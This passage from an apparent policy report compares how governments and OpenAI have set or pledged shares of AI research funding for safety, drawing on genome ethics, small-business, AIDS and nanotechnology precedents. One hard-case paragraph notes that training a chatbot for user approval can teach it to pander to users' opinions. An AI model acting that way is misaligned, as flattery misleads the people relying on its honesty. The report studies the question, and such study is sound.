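| Safe and Trusted AI, IndiaAI Mission (2024) | 20.5 crore rupees | 10,372 crore rupees | 0.2% |
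| Australia's AI Safety Institute (2025) | A$29.9 million | About A$460 million | About 6% |
| UK AI Security Institute (October 2026) | £120 million | £621 million | 19% |

The packages contain very different things, and none of them is a research budget, so these ratios do not show that Britain is ten times as committed to AI safety as Canada.

About C$2 billion of Canada's package was for computing power, including data centres and help for companies that need computing time. Without that money, the institute's share of the package rises from 2 percent to about 12 percent. Canada also funds AI research through its ordinary research councils, whose grants aren't in the package, and some of that work may concern safety. So 2 percent could be too low or too high as an estimate of safety's share of Canada's public AI research funding, and the announcement doesn't show which.

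India's ratio is the only one in the table that supports a firm conclusion, which is that the Mission reserved almost nothing for safety when it began. The safety line is about 205 million rupees over five years, or roughly $2.5 million. That is only about half a percent of the Mission's budget even after excluding 4,563 crore rupees for computing and 1,943 crore to finance start-ups (a crore is 10 million). The share for safety research may be smaller still, because the government said the money would also pay for checklists and governance guidelines.

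Australia's total comes from its National AI Plan, which counts more than A$460 million of existing funding for AI "and related initiatives". The institute's funding was new, so it isn't clear whether it belongs in that total, but its share is about 6 percent either way. Part of the institute's job is to advise regulators, which a strict definition of research would exclude.

Budget figures also cover different periods, which makes them hard to compare. Canada's and India's sums each cover five years, while ministers often announce other funding for one year or for no stated period. Suppose a government sets aside 50 for a safety institute over five years and 100 for AI grants in the coming year. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 50 percent. If the institute's money is spread evenly, however, it gets 10 that year, which is 10 percent of the amount for grants and 9 percent of the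 two combined.

### Britain's "security" spending

The British package shows how much can depend on a label. On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the government announced a set of AI investments. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists four under the heading of AI security:

- £165 million for biosecurity, including a £100 million laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. The other £65 million is for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures.
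- £120 million more for the AI Security Institute, for testing and research on AI systems and for technical standards.
- £70 million for a centre that will use AI tools to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure.
- £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield", which will use AI agents in cyber defence and includes a £25 million fund for British innovators.

The listed security programs add up to £415 million. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports another £206 million in named allocations, including £60 million for a fund that invests in British AI companies and £18 million for a chip-design academy. Security accounts for 67 percent of the combined £621 million, twice the one-third floor. The government didn't publish the £621 million total or present the package as a response to the one-third proposals.

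Most of the security money isn't for AI safety research in the narrow sense. The biosecurity laboratory and both cyber programmes use AI as a tool against other threats. A system that scans hospital networks for weak passwords, for example, may be very worthwhile, but it doesn't make AI systems safer. Only the £120 million for the AI Security Institute, 19 percent of the listed total, is clearly for studying the risks of AI itself.

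The 19 percent figure is also questionable because much of the £621 million isn't for research, including the money for buying shares in start-ups and most of the spending on local partnerships. The budget lines that look most like research total £383 million. They are the AI Security Institute, the biosecurity programme, £60 million for "research and procurement", £23 million for an institute on the economics of AI, and a £15 million challenge prize. The AI Security Institute accounts for 31 percent of that total, or 38 percent without the £65 million for tracking diseases and developing medical countermeasures, which is arguably not AI research.

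| What counts as safety | What counts as the total | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Everything under "security" (£415m) | All listed allocations (£621m) | 67% |
| AI Security Institute (£120m) | All listed allocations (£621m) | 19% |
| AI Security Institute (£120m) | Lines that look like research (£383m) | 31% |
| AI Security Institute (£120m) | The same, without disease tracking and countermeasures (£318m) | 38% |

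The same package therefore falls short of one-third on two of these counts and meets it on the other two, and someone could defend any of the last three in good faith. Even the 67 percent figure isn't absurd under the *Science* version of the letter by Bengio and colleagues, which includes defences against AI-enabled threats. Whether it holds would depend on how much of the biosecurity and cyber work is research into attacks that AI makes easier.

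The Budget itself added more money. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) puts the final package at over £700 million, including £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. This is much closer than a cyber shield to the concerns of the scientists who proposed reserving a third. But at least part of the unit's job is emergency response. If it spends its money on monitoring systems and responding to incidents, a strict count of research spending would exclude most of it, even though ministers would certainly cite the unit if asked about loss of control.

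Company contributions complicate the count further. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes the laboratory as having up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments. Up to £200 million of this comes from OpenAI and Anthropic as computing, model credits and technical support. These contributions aren't public money, and credits cost the companies less than their list price. Adding the £200 million to both the "security" figure and the total would raise the "security" share from 67 to 75 percent without any increase in public spending.

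These figures don't show what share of Britain's total AI research spending goes to safety. The £120 million comes on top of the institute's existing budget, and the package leaves out the AI grants that the research councils make every year.

### The Genesis Mission and the size of the total

In the United States the bigger problem is the denominator, the total public budget for AI research. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in scientific research, by executive order in November 2025. In July 2026 the government announced more than $5 billion for it. According to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), over 15 agencies will contribute research awards, datasets and facilities.

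That is more than all the AI research in NITRD's tables for 2025, which came to $4.2 billion. It is hard to decide whether that money belongs in the same total. Suppose a chemist uses an existing AI model to search for better battery materials. The money pays for chemistry, and no AI system becomes more capable or safer. But the project is part of a national programme on AI for science, and an official could easily report it as AI research.

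This example assumes a hypothetical safety budget of $420 million, or 10 percent of the 2025 total, and exactly $5 billion for Genesis.

| How officials count Genesis | AI research total in one year | Safety share | One third of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not as AI research, or already in the total | $4.2 billion | 10% | $1.4 billion |
| As additional AI research, over three years | $5.9 billion | 7.2% | $2.0 billion |
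| As additional AI research, over two years | $6.7 billion | 6.3% | $2.2 billion |
| As additional AI research, all in one year | $9.2 billion | 4.6% | $3.1 billion |

If the government classified the work of chemists and biologists as AI research, the safety share could fall by more than half even if no safety project ended. A one-third floor would then require the government to spend up to $1.7 billion more a year on safety. That might be defensible if AI in laboratories brings new dangers, but a change in classification is an odd basis for deciding how much to spend on them.

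The parts of the $5 billion cover different periods. Skinner reports that the Department of War expects to commit over $200 million in fiscal year 2026 and over $1.3 billion in 2027. GovConWire reports that the Department of Energy's part includes $60 million for nuclear energy over three years, and lists about $560 million from the NSF, mostly for 20 automated laboratories. The last row of the table, which puts the whole amount in one year, is therefore unrealistic, and a figure between the two rows above it seems more likely.

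These amounts are hard to reconcile with NITRD's tables. The NSF's Genesis money is more than the $517 million it requested for all AI research in 2026. The $1.3 billion for defence in 2027 is about twice what the Department of War and DARPA together proposed for AI research in 2026. Either AI research spending is about to grow very fast, or agencies are counting a good deal of spending under Genesis that they wouldn't have reported to NITRD as AI. The 2027 edition of the tables should help show which.

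Much of the Genesis Mission's funding probably isn't new. Kratsios told the House science committee that the money would come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies, and Kovac reports that overall federal research funding is set to fall in 2027. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Kratsios's account and Gil's denial could both be true if agencies are choosing to redirect their own budgets.

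The safety share depends more on whether the money already counted as AI research than on whether it is new. If an agency moves $100 million from ordinary chemistry grants to AI-assisted chemistry, public spending stays the same but the AI total may rise by $100 million, which would lower the safety share without any cut to safety research. If the agency takes the money from an existing machine learning programme instead, the AI total doesn't change. If that programme was funding interpretability, the safety share falls because safety research has been cut.

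Some of the Genesis money could count as safety spending. The Department of War's main project is a computing system for biosecurity, and Skinner says its funding will grow from $30 million in 2026 to $150 million in 2027. An official could report the system as safety spending by the same reasoning that puts Britain's biosecurity laboratory under AI security, which would raise the safety budget in the example from $420 million to $570 million.

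Measuring safety as a share of core AI alone would exclude most of the chemistry from the total. It would also shrink the 2024 total by 43 percent and leave out any safety research that agencies had filed under robotics or human-machine interaction.

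## What happened where a research share was fixed or pledged

No government seems to have reserved a share of its AI research budget for safety, but the United States has used fixed percentages for other kinds of research since the 1980s. Congress wrote two into law, one for research on the ethics of genetics and one for research by small companies. A third, for AIDS research, lasted more than 20 years as an informal understanding. Nanotechnology had no fixed share, but the government published a figure for spending on safety research, and auditors checked it. OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power is the only one of the five cases in this section that concerns AI.

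None of these shares came near a third. The largest in a public budget was about 10 percent.

### Five percent for the ethics of the genome

The Human Genome Project, which began in 1990, set out to read all of a human being's DNA. The results were likely to raise hard questions, such as whether an insurer could turn away somebody with a risky gene. Congress reserved money for research on such questions in the *National Institutes of Health Revitalization Act of 1993*, which requires the director of the NIH's genome institute to make available "not less than 5 percent" of the institute's appropriation each year. The rule is still in the U.S. Code, under the title *The Public Health and Welfare*.

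The ethics share is unusually easy to calculate because it is 5 percent of the institute's appropriation from Congress, which anyone can look up. An appropriation of $600 million would mean $30 million for ethics.

The numerator, meaning the spending that counts toward the share, is defined more loosely. The U.S. Code's *Purpose of Institute* describes it as reviewing and funding proposals on "the ethical and legal issues associated with the genome project", including patents, so the cost of reviewing proposals seems to count as well as the grants. The law doesn't mention social questions, although the programme is called Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI). A study of how families cope with news of an inherited disease, for example, fits the programme's name better than the law's wording.

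The U.S. Code's *42 U.S.C. § 285s. Purpose of Institute* lets the director go below 5 percent only by certifying to a House and a Senate committee that too few proposals met the NIH's review requirements. This addresses the worry that a field has too few good researchers to use the money, because the institute can obey the law without paying for weak work.

The same section doesn't require a yearly report on the percentage, so Congress hears about it only if the director wants to spend less. The ELSI Research Advisors' *Report to the National Advisory Council for Human Genome Research* (2005) describes an outside group, set up in 2000, that reported periodically to the institute's advisory council on the state of the programme. Its job was to advise on the research, not to audit the share.

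The money has paid for work on subjects such as genetic privacy, discrimination by insurers and employers, and informed consent. Critics have complained since the early 1990s that the programme produced plenty of scholarship but had no reliable way of getting it to policymakers. A reserved share for AI safety could have the same problem, since it can pay for a study of how companies should monitor their models but can't make companies read it.

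The genome reserve is probably the closest precedent in purpose for an AI safety share, since it takes money from the budget for developing a technology and spends it on studying the technology's consequences. But it is much easier to tell which work counts toward the genome reserve. A lawyer writing about gene patents and a chemist sequencing DNA do plainly different work, while an AI safety researcher and a capability researcher may run similar experiments on the same model. The Singapore Consensus definition of safety research covers only technical research, so it would exclude most ELSI-style work on AI.

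### The small-business percentage

The longest-running fixed share is for small companies. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 97-219* (1982) required every federal agency with an extramural research budget above $100 million to spend at least 0.2 percent of it on a Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme in the first year. Congress has since raised the rate many times, to 2.5 percent in 1997 and 3.2 percent from 2017, according to govinfo's text of the current law. Agencies with extramural budgets of $1 billion or more must spend a further 0.45 percent on STTR, a sister programme for small companies that work with universities or other research institutions.

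Only awards that an agency makes through the SBIR programme count. If the air force hires a ten-person firm to develop a sensor under an ordinary research contract, the contract doesn't count, even though the firm is small and the work is research. This makes relabelling hard. An agency could still move an already planned project into the programme, but it would have to run a competition for it under the programme's rules.

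The denominator, an agency's extramural budget, is harder to determine. The law defines it as the agency's total research obligations minus work by its own employees in government facilities. Exceptions include the intelligence agencies and naval reactors at the Department of Energy. Because obligations are only final at the end of the year, an agency has to estimate its requirement before it knows the total.

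Agencies must explain their calculations to the Small Business Administration (SBA) within four months of receiving their appropriations, then, after the year ends, report what they spent. The SBA reports to Congress on whether each agency complied. Congress also ordered audits from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its audit body.

GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2013) reports that eight of the 11 agencies in SBIR, and four of the five in STTR, did not consistently spend the required amount in fiscal years 2006 to 2011. In total, though, agencies spent $13.04 billion on SBIR against a requirement of $13.12 billion, a shortfall of 0.6 percent. The Department of Defense fell $186 million short, while the other agencies together exceeded their requirements by $106 million.

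Agencies gave GAO several reasons for missing the required percentage in a given year. Congress often passed the budget months late, so officials held back awards until they knew the final amount. Agencies could also carry research money into a second year, but the percentage applied to each year separately. NASA said a company it had chosen might merge with another and become too big to qualify.

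But those totals rest on requirements that the agencies calculated themselves, and GAO found that some agencies had left out money they should have counted. The worst case was the Department of Transportation, which excluded the Federal Aviation Administration's research budget and didn't provide a legal authority for doing so when GAO asked. By its own calculation, the department had to spend $43 million over the six years, and it spent $36 million, or 84 percent. Counting the excluded budget would have raised the requirement by $34.7 million, to about $78 million, so the department spent less than half of what it should have.

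Agencies also used different methods to estimate their requirements when their budgets came late. The National Institute of Standards and Technology used the previous year's SBIR spending. NASA took the extramural share of its research budget from the previous year and applied it to the new total. If an agency had a research budget of 1,000 last year, of which 400 was extramural, and spent the required 2.5 percent of that 400, it spent 10. If its budget is 1,200 this year, the first method might give a requirement of 10 again, and the second gives 12. If the extramural part turns out to be 540, the correct requirement is 13.5. Under the first method, an agency that spent too little last year might also set a lower requirement this year.

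In 1998 some officials already believed that agencies were interpreting the extramural budget differently, according to GAO's *Federal Research*. The 2013 audit led to a series of follow-ups, and compliance improved. GAO reported that nine of the 11 agencies met the SBIR requirement by fiscal year 2014. For 2013, however, it found that three agencies had either not listed the programmes they left out or not explained why they left them out.

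For fiscal year 2015, more than 30 years after Congress set the percentage, GAO couldn't tell whether the Department of Defense or the Environmental Protection Agency had complied, because neither had submitted its extramural obligations. GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2017) reports that eight of the other nine agencies met the requirement. Defense was the largest contributor, with nearly half of all SBIR spending in 2011. The Environmental Protection Agency began submitting the data for 2018. In 2019, Defense instead proposed to Congress a different way of calculating its requirement, which it said would bring it into compliance without effectively changing the amount it had to spend.

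The SBA has also been slow to publish its annual reports. In September 2013, it still hadn't sent Congress the reports for 2009 to 2011. As of July 2026, its latest report covered fiscal year 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). Agencies obligated $4.4 billion through SBIR and $662 million through STTR in fiscal year 2022.

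The programmes' legal authority expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress took more than six months to renew it. The renewal, which President Trump signed on 13 April 2026, runs to September 2031. It adds security checks on applicants and limits how many proposals one company can submit, but keeps the percentages the same. An AI safety share set by a law with an expiry date could lapse in the same way, regardless of the danger from AI at the time.

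The small-business rule is useful as a model for AI mostly because of how it counts spending. The test is who receives the money and through which programme, so nobody has to judge what the research is about. An AI safety share could also count by programme, including only awards from dedicated safety programmes. That count would be reliable, but it would miss most safety work, judging by the FAS study of NSF grants.

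### Ten percent for AIDS

In the early 1990s, members of Congress and NIH officials agreed to spend about 10 percent of the NIH's budget on AIDS research. AIDS had become the leading cause of death among Americans aged 25 to 44. Kaiser (2015), in *HIV/AIDS still deserves the funding it gets!*, describes the deal as both a cap and a guarantee. Campaigners had pushed AIDS funding up quickly in the 1980s, and lawmakers agreed to hold it at 10 percent of the budget each year. The National Academies put the share at already 9.7 percent around the start of the 1990s.

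Congress repeated the percentage in the reports that accompany spending bills but never wrote it into law. A 1993 statute did require the NIH to treat AIDS money as a separate budget. The share was measured against the NIH's whole budget, which was public. The amount counted as AIDS spending depended on the NIH's institutes, which cover different diseases and organs. They sent their AIDS plans to the NIH's Office of AIDS Research, which allocated the money and could move up to 3 percent of it between institutes during the year. COSSA, an association of social science organisations, reports that more than 200 experts took part in the yearly planning.

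This arrangement kept the total near 10 percent without ensuring that all of it went to AIDS. A pilot study by NIH staff eventually found that 15 percent of the grants did not mention HIV or AIDS in the title or abstract. A review of grants due for renewal in 2016 rated 242 of 832 as low priority. These made up 29 percent of the grants and 16 percent of the money, or $65 million. Science's *NIH drops special 10% set-aside for AIDS research* reports that they included basic virology and immunology, and that some of the scientists didn't know AIDS money was paying for their work. Any relabelling happened inside the institutes, so an auditor who only checked whether researchers had exaggerated their work's relevance to AIDS would have missed it.

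Quality may have suffered too. At the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute, 42 percent of AIDS proposals won funding in 2012, compared with 18 percent of the others. Critics took the gap to mean that the institute had lowered its standards to use up its AIDS allocation, but the AIDS proposals may also have been better. Senator Bill Cassidy, who wanted to move money out of AIDS research, presented the figures at a hearing. The Treatment Action Group (2015), which campaigns for AIDS research, wrote to two senators that several of his statements there were incorrect or misleading, and it specifically objected to remarks about this institute.

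A percentage that seems reasonable for a whole agency may not suit all of its parts. Thomas Insel, the director of the mental health institute, was surprised to find that the institute was spending $180 million a year on AIDS, 12 percent of its budget and nearly as much as it spent on disorders such as anxiety and schizophrenia. He moved some of the grants and staff to the infectious disease institute.

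In August 2015 the NIH published new priorities for AIDS money. Vaccines, better treatments and research toward a cure came first. Low-priority work could no longer use AIDS money at all, such as a study of malaria that didn't involve HIV. For projects that were only partly about AIDS, the NIH adopted a standard scale, which Eisinger (2015), in *Update on the Office of AIDS Research*, sets out:

| Part of the project about AIDS | Part of the cost charged to AIDS money |
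|---|---|
| Under 10% | 0% |
| 10–25% | 25% |
| 26–50% | 50% |
| 51–75% | 75% |
| 76–100% | 100% |

The scale is easy to use, but it rounds up everywhere except at the bottom. If the AIDS shares of mixed projects were spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, the average would be 50 percent, but the NIH would charge 60 percent of the projects' cost to AIDS. Small changes in wording can also bring a project much more AIDS money. A $1 million project that is 25 percent about AIDS gets $250,000, while one that is 26 percent gets $500,000.

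By then support for the fixed share was weakening. Deaths directly attributed to HIV in the United States had fallen from 45,000 in 1995 to 7,000 in 2013, and one congressman complained that the NIH spent a hundred times as much per death on AIDS as on heart disease. Congress left its usual instruction on the 10 percent share out of the report on the 2015 spending bill. In December 2015 the NIH's director, Francis Collins, dropped the share, saying that no other disease had one and that the case for keeping it was "not a defensible one". AIDS campaigners defended the share by pointing to the global epidemic, which was still killing large numbers of people, and to progress toward a vaccine.

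NIH funding for AIDS research stayed at about $3 billion in 2016, according to KFF's *NIH AIDS Research Budget To Remain About $3B In FY16*. By late 2025 it was about $3.3 billion, according to the NIH Office of AIDS Research's *70th OARAC Meeting Minutes*. Meanwhile, the NIH's total budget grew from around $30 billion to $47 billion in 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). AIDS research therefore fell from 10 percent of the total to about 7 percent. Under the old 10 percent rule, it would have received roughly $1.4 billion more a year.

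The AIDS share resembles an AI safety share in the ways that matter most for deciding which projects count. Some basic science fell inside it and some outside, many projects served several purposes, and the agencies that did the counting also had money to allocate. The main difference is that HIV is a single virus, so a reviewer can at least ask whether a project involves it, while AI safety has no equivalent test.

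### Nanotechnology safety without a floor

Nanotechnology is the engineering of matter at the scale of a billionth of a metre. By the mid-2000s companies were putting nanomaterials into consumer products, and nobody knew much about what the particles did in lungs or rivers. Some scientists, campaigners and business groups wanted the US government to reserve a minimum share of its nanotechnology research budget for studying these risks, often suggesting 10 percent, but Congress never set a minimum.

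The National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates the work of 25 agencies, reported that agencies spent $37.7 million on research into environmental, health and safety risks in 2006, or 3 percent of a $1.3 billion total. It counted a project only if studying those risks was the project's main aim.

For *Nanotechnology* (2008), GAO checked the projects behind the figure. Of the 119 that five agencies had listed as safety research, 22 weren't focused on whether nanotechnology is dangerous. Many of those were about using nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards. GAO calculated that the 22 accounted for about 20 percent of the money, so the real amount was closer to $30 million, or 2.3 percent of the total.

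This is the same confusion as counting an AI system for cyber defence as AI safety research. A particle that removes arsenic from water is good for the environment, but studying it doesn't show whether the particle itself is toxic. GAO blamed the reporting system, which had no convenient place for such projects, and a lack of guidance on how to divide the cost of mixed ones. It didn't accuse anyone of padding the figure. The agencies had no percentage to reach, but they had a political reason to look diligent. Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Requests GAO Review of NNI* quotes a letter in which a committee and a caucus asked GAO for a review and complained of "a lack of transparency" about how much federal funding went to studying the risks.

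Four years later, GAO found that reported safety spending had risen to $90 million by 2010, about 5 percent of the total. But it couldn't tell whether 18 percent of the 2010 projects it reviewed were mainly about the risks. Agencies still had no detailed guidance and didn't always report comparable data. If none of the doubtful projects qualified and they were of average size, the real share was about 4 percent.

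So the share probably did rise without a floor, and the error rate hardly changed. This is the closest case to AI safety in subject matter, because researchers were studying the dangers of a technology that the same agencies were developing. Safety research may even have been easier to separate from other research than it would be for AI, since a toxicity test doesn't usually improve a nanoparticle's performance. Officials still misclassified almost a fifth of the projects, even though they had no quota to fill. If an agency reported that a third of its AI money went to safety, and a similar fraction of that money was misclassified, the true share would be about 27 percent.

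### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This wording fixes the base at what OpenAI had secured by that date, but leaves the schedule unclear. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* that nobody told the team whether it would get 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

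With a fixed base, even a generous reading would have given safety a small part of OpenAI's computing over four years. If the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of computing a year, and its capacity then doubled every year, it would do 100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,500 units in that time. On the generous reading, safety would get 20 units every year, for a total of 80, or 5.3 percent. If it instead got 5 units a year, its total would be 20, or 1.3 percent.

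The team got much less computing than it expected. Six people familiar with its work told Kahn that its allocation never came close to 20 percent of the July 2023 amount. It received computing through OpenAI's ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely turned down its requests for more. A New Yorker investigation later put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, according to daily.dev's short summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*.

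Kahn's anonymous sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after the board tried and failed to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and one said it had been there from the start. But they agreed on the main point, and Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said publicly when he resigned in May 2024 that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 that month and moved its members to other work.

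OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment, but Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike in public. They thanked him, agreed that safety work had to keep improving, and described an approach with more emphasis on testing the models then in development. Their reply, as Kahn quotes it, includes no figure for computing power.

It is still hard to prove that OpenAI broke the promise as written. The four years end in July 2027, and on the last of the three readings, nearly all of the computing could come in the final year. The pledge was also to an effort rather than a team, so the company could count other safety work toward it. But if nobody can show that a promise was broken until it expires, it is of little use to the people it was supposed to support. OpenAI had not agreed on a way to measure it, had no duty to report and had given no outsider access to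 its records. The public learned about the dispute only because employees talked to a reporter, some of them afraid of losing their jobs or their shares.

The share that the industry as a whole devoted to safety was no easier to check. When CBS News asked AI labs about theirs in 2025, none gave a figure that could be compared with the third Hinton had called for.

OpenAI's pledge is the only one of the five that was for AI safety research, but a public funder's pledge would be easier to check than a company's, because the funder's budget is mostly public and an auditor such as GAO can usually demand its records. The wording could still be just as vague. A minister who promised "20 percent of this year's AI budget for safety over the next four years" would leave officials with the same three readings.

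### What made a share checkable

| Case | Share | Can outsiders work out the total? | What decides whether spending counts | Who checks | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genome ethics | At least 5% | Yes, from the appropriation | The proposal's subject | Congress, if the director wants to spend less | Still law |
| Small business (SBIR) | At least 3.2% | Only once agencies report their obligations | The recipient and the programme | SBA and GAO | Renewed to 2031 |
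| AIDS research | About 10% | Yes, from the NIH's budget | The project's subject, as the NIH judged it | The NIH's own AIDS office | Dropped in 2015 |
| Nanotechnology safety | None fixed | Yes, from the published total | The project's main aim | GAO | Reported share rose from 3% to about 5% |
| OpenAI | 20% of a past amount | No | Unclear | Nobody | Team disbanded in 2024 |

A clear denominator helped less than one might expect. The AIDS share had a very clear one, and the NIH kept to the percentage for two decades, but a good part of the money shifted to general virology and other subjects. The small-business rule had a messy denominator but a clear numerator, and its failures were easier to find and fix. GAO could calculate how much money the Department of Transportation had left out. Doing the same for the AIDS money would have required rereading the grants.

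The most serious errors were also not visible in the published figures. By its own figures, the Department of Transportation was 16 percent short, but the actual shortfall was more than half. The nanotechnology figure seemed correct until GAO went through the list of projects. In both cases the auditors needed to see which programmes an agency had excluded or which projects it had included.

GAO could only recommend changes, and some agencies took years to make them. Still, repeated audits seem to have worked better than single ones. Eight of 11 agencies missed the small-business target at least once in an earlier six-year period, but nine of 11 met it in 2014. The improvement is probably real, although it is easier to comply for one year than for six. The NIH's review of its AIDS grants also continued after 2015. Projects that matched its priorities rose from 83 percent of the portfolio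 to more than 95 percent in 2019, according to the NIH Office of AIDS Research's *OARAC 50th Meeting Minutes*. The NIH was judging its own work, but the rise came after it gave up the fixed share, when institutes no longer had a 10 percent total to fill.

### What the share itself changed

The best evidence that a fixed share raises spending is that AIDS research funding grew by only about a tenth in the ten years after its share ended in 2015, while the NIH's budget grew by more than half. Before that, the two had grown together. The loss of the share can't explain the whole gap, because Congress gave it up when lawmakers had already begun to care more about other diseases, especially Alzheimer's, and AIDS funding might have slowed anyway. But the rule made increases automatic, which probably delayed the debate over priorities for years. Whether this was good depends on whether the extra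 money did more for health than it would have elsewhere, and by 2015 Collins no longer thought the case for the share was strong enough.

The small-business figures suggest that a minimum tends to become the normal amount. Agencies could spend more than the law required, but over six years their spending was within 1 percent of the requirement as they had calculated it. Homeland Security and Education exceeded theirs by more than a fifth, though their programmes were small. A government that sets a minimum for AI safety should probably expect spending to stay close to it.

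NIH institutes most likely stretched their definitions to fill a quota, since they had to use their AIDS allocations every year. But the nanotechnology audits show that officials made similar mistakes without a quota, so some of the drift at the NIH would have happened anyway. A fixed share still gives people a reason to leave such mistakes uncorrected.

More money can also improve a field, so an early shortage of good proposals is less worrying. Insel told Kaiser that after the mental health institute increased its spending on autism, "we saw better proposals." That was a deliberate increase for one subject, and Insel had an interest in its success because he had made the decision. The waiver in the genome law would let a funder try this without having to spend the whole amount before proposals improved.

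## Deciding which research counts as safety research

A definition of safety research for a reserved share has to be clear enough that an agency and an outside auditor who read the same grant will usually agree on whether it counts. It doesn't have to settle what AI safety is. A published list of topics, with rulings on difficult cases, is probably clear enough. Neither such a list nor any existing measurement can guarantee that the research makes anyone safer.

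### What four definitions include

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the previous edition of the 2026 agenda, sorts technical research into three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that people can trust, and monitoring and controlling them after release. NIST's 2023 risk management framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI systems. Such systems work dependably, don't endanger people, hold up under attack, protect privacy and keep harmful bias in check. Their developers are open about them and answer for the results, and users can understand why a system produced a given output. A funder would have to adapt this list, because NIST wrote it to describe qualities of a system rather than topics for grants.

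The UK AI Security Institute has a narrower remit. When the British government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, ministers said it would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. ETO's *How we define AI safety* gives the most carefully worded definition, which ETO uses to count papers. The definition covers research on making AI systems do their intended jobs "with minimal adverse side effects" in real conditions, and lists topics that ordinarily count and topics that don't.

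| Topic | Singapore Consensus | NIST | UK AI Security Institute | ETO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Only as a social effect to measure | Yes | No | Yes, for bias in AI systems |
| Privacy | Only as a social effect to measure | Yes | Not listed | Mostly no |
| Cybersecurity | Attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI | Attacks on AI systems | Mainly attacks that use AI | Attacks on AI systems |
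| Biosecurity | Yes | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
| Social science and governance | Social effects, yes; policy, no | Accountability and transparency | Some, on effects on society | Governance of particular systems, yes; public policy, mostly no |
| Misuse | Yes | Partly, under security | Yes | Malicious inputs only |
| Loss of human control | Yes | Not named, though "safe" includes being able to shut a system down | Yes | Yes, under monitoring and control |

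No topic clearly counts as safety research under all four definitions. A study of bias in hiring software clearly counts under NIST's list and ETO's definition, and a test of whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen clearly counts under the other two. A funder that switched from NIST's list to the British remit would stop counting its fairness and privacy projects toward the safety share and start counting its biosecurity projects, without changing any of the projects.

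Some of the boundaries are also imprecise. The Singapore Consensus leaves out policy research but includes studies of how AI affects jobs and mental health, and of how institutions could adapt to AI systems that act on their own, so an economist studying AI and wages could qualify. Toner and Acharya define safety research by "unintended behavior", which leaves it unclear whether research on misuse counts, because a model that writes malware on request is doing what its user intended. ETO sensibly has its readers assume, unless there is evidence otherwise, that developers don't intend a system to do things a reasonable outsider would condemn.

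### Five hard cases

Training from human feedback counts under ETO's definition, which includes alignment with human intentions and research on specifying rewards. It also fits the Singapore Consensus, which includes turning human feedback into automated supervision. But the Consensus warns that training a chatbot to win users' approval can teach it to pander to their opinions, so a project that raises users' ratings might make the system less honest. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that Toner and Acharya thought reward learning, the wider field that includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, fitted less neatly under the safety label, and that some of the papers they had grouped there were about robotics. A workable rule would count research on whether feedback training makes a model honest and controllable, and exclude research that only makes its answers more popular.

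Interpretability is the largest topic among the 2,328 safety papers counted in *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, with 657. The classifier had a separate class for explainability, so a tool that shows a doctor which part of a scan led to a diagnosis probably wouldn't count, while a study of how a language model represents deception would. Both count as safety research for NIST and ETO. Alignment training, which includes much of the work on human feedback, is next, with 457. Without these two topics, safety's share of the conference papers would fall from 4.2 to 2.2 percent.

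Robustness research ranges from stopping attackers to improving ordinary reliability. ETO counts all of it as safety research, including work on noisy or unfamiliar data. Research that helps a car read road signs in snow makes the car safer, but it also makes it a better product, so the maker has good reason to fund the work. The British remit would exclude that research but include a project on stopping people from bypassing a model's safeguards.

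An evaluation funded as safety research can be used to measure capabilities after the grant ends. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, was created for experiments on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The Singapore Consensus counts this purpose as safety research. However, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses GPQA as one of its two measures of general knowledge, and developers use it to show how capable their models are. The Consensus also counts tests for dangerous abilities as safety research, but notes that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities, as opposed to just testing for them, could be too sensitive to share.

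ETO's definition excludes AI that defends computer networks. It rules out using AI to solve safety problems that exist independently in other fields, and gives intrusion detection as an example. The US government's budget categories could include this work, since they group defences against AI-driven cyberattacks with interpretability. The Singapore Consensus also includes strengthening information security against attacks that use AI. But a good intrusion detector works whether or not the attacker used AI, so if only defences against AI-driven attacks count, applicants can qualify by adding "AI-driven" to a proposal's title. ETO's exclusion is easier to apply, though it leaves out some work that would reduce the harm AI can do.

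### Testing whether safety scores just follow capability

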